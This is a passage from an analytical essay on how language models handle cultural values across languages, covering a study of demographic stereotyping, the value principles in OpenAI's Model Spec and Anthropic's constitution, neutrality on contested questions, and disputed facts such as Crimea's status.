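Profiles improved the match for five of the seven models, and all five gave answers that were closer to the group's than the person's own more than half the time. To check that the models weren't just moving toward the middle, Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times. Those five models' answers shifted more toward the real groups than the shuffled ones on all six attributes. Five of the seven models also exaggerated the differences between groups, although other tests found that models make whole societies look too similar.

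Zhong and colleagues conclude that models gain accuracy by erasing individuals. That is partly unfair, because anyone who knows only a person's group should guess near the middle of the group's answers. Suppose three people answer a question 1, 3 and 5. Guessing 3 for everyone is off by an average of 1.33 points, while guessing the answer of a randomly chosen member is off by 1.78. Yet a model that always guessed 3 would get the worst possible score for stereotyping. A high score therefore reflects how little information a profile contains about a person's values, as well as the model's reliance on stereotypes.

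The conversations reduced stereotyping in every model. In three of four models tested on 80 real conversations, the answers also moved away from the group's. Zhong and colleagues suggest that assistants should remember a user's past conversations rather than demographic labels. But answers can move away from the group's without getting closer to the person's. After the invented conversations, GPT-5.1 and three other models matched people less well than they had with no information. A conversation about investments probably doesn't reveal much about someone's views on religion or sex.

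The profiles named a continent but not a country, so the study is better evidence about demographic labels than about any one culture. The concern still applies to prompts that name a country, which can make a model's writing more stereotypical. If a model predicts that an older Egyptian man considers homosexuality unjustifiable, it will probably be right more often than not. But it may be wrong about a man who is gay or has a gay son, whom the assumption could harm most.

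A model could ask users about their values instead of guessing, much as Re³Culture did with people in four Asian countries. That removes the stereotype, but a model that adapts fully to whatever users believe will never disagree with them, and some of them will want help harming others.

### The same principles in every language

A developer might therefore keep some principles the same for every user and in every language. Human rights are the usual candidate, and the argument for them is that a person's protection from abuse shouldn't depend on how popular that protection is locally.

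The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, bans content that demeans people for traits such as race, religion, gender or sexual orientation (OpenAI, 2025). The ban is a root-level rule, which users and developers can't override. Under it, the model should refuse when a user asks for taunts to use on a gay child at school, and nothing in the rule suggests a different answer in Arabic.

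On this view, ChatGPT's three identical answers about homosexuality might be a success. Wang and colleagues count them as evidence of dominance, so the data can't show which description is right.

Human rights don't clearly settle the survey item either, because they concern how people may treat one another and the item concerns moral approval. Someone can believe that homosexuality is never justifiable and also oppose sending anyone to prison for it. Human rights would give a model a firm answer about prison, but the model would need a further principle to tell a religious user that their moral belief is mistaken.

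A uniform stance can still favour one culture over another. ChatGPT's answer was one step from the English reference and three from the Arabic one, so Arabic speakers would have had to change their views much more to agree with it. Critics have made the same complaint about human rights from the start. In 1947, the American Anthropological Association warned the United Nations against a declaration based only on the values of Western Europe and America.

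Defenders of universal rights can answer that the origin of an idea doesn't show whether it is true. The history is also more mixed than critics suggest. Charles Malik of Lebanon and P. C. Chang of China helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 1948 Egypt, Iraq, Lebanon and Syria voted for it, while Saudi Arabia abstained.

This defence covers only a limited set of questions. It doesn't justify telling parents everywhere that independence matters more than obedience, or recommending nursing homes as readily in Shanghai as in Chicago. A developer could give the same answers about rights everywhere and let other answers vary, but would then have to decide which questions are about rights.

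Anthropic describes the behaviour it wants from Claude in a document it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules. A model with a stable character would presumably have much the same values in every language. But in the version published in January 2026, Anthropic also asks Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. This aim can conflict with keeping a stable character when the values of a user's culture differ from Claude's.

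### Declining to take a side

A model can also discuss a question without giving its own opinion. In its January 2026 text, Anthropic asks Claude not to volunteer an opinion on contested political subjects. OpenAI comes closest to this position in its latest Model Spec, announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), GPT should approach questions objectively by default. Users can explicitly ask it to take a perspective, but it shouldn't infer such a request from what it thinks they would like to hear.

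For the survey item, this rules out a model agreeing simply because the question is in Arabic. Arabic and English speakers could both still ask for the case for the traditional religious view.

OpenAI justifies this restraint partly by its own position. In *our approach to the model spec*, the company says that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The new Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, also warns that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants.

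Other parts of the update are harder to apply across cultures. OpenAI has added a default that GPT should follow relevant social norms, and guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what people want. For an Arabic speaker in Michigan, it isn't obvious whose norms are relevant. If a user's stored memories include visits to a mosque, a model might reasonably mention Ramadan in a meal plan, but inferring the user's view of homosexuality from those visits would be stereotyping.

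A model can also convey a position by declining to answer. If it readily says that slavery is wrong but won't say whether homosexuality is, it has treated the second question as open, and both a gay user and a religious conservative might object to that. Refusing to discuss the subject at all is worse, because it withholds information. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reports that an earlier version of the Spec already prohibited models from steering users by leaving out key perspectives.

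A model can't stay neutral in every task, and a rule about stated opinions doesn't cover all the choices it has to make. An email asking a boss for leave has to be more deferential or less so, and a story about a daughter who wants to move out has to end somehow.

Models also don't always follow their developers' published policies. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own guidelines, using the developers' own models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent.

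People outside OpenAI have had some say in these rules, but they were not a representative group. The company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review how its models behave on questions involving values. About a third of them lived in the United States. Participants could explain their choices in their native language, but they all had to be able to read English. This excluded Egyptians who read only Arabic, for example, who are among those most likely to notice an English default.

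### Facts that are also disputed

A country's government can decide its holidays, but it can't settle every factual question. Russia and Ukraine, for example, each declare that Crimea is part of their territory. In 2014, the UN General Assembly affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity by 100 votes to 11. A model that always gave the local answer would give Russians and Ukrainians different answers about which country Crimea belongs to, and few people who want models to use local holidays would want that.

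The same difficulty arises with history, since the 2023 lists covered heroes as well as holidays. We can check whether Genghis Khan was Mongolian, but calling him a hero is a judgement, and people in Mongolia and Iraq may well disagree about it. Some governments also teach false historical claims, so matching local sources can make a factual answer worse.

Disputes about values also involve factual questions. OpenAI's 2025 Spec includes an example in which a user requests a paragraph against conversion therapy, which tries to change people's sexual orientation or gender identity. The approved answer cites medical bodies' findings that the practice lacks scientific validity and is linked to higher rates of depression and suicidal thoughts. A father in Cairo who asks whether such therapy would help his son can get the same information in Arabic, whatever he or his son believes about homosexuality.
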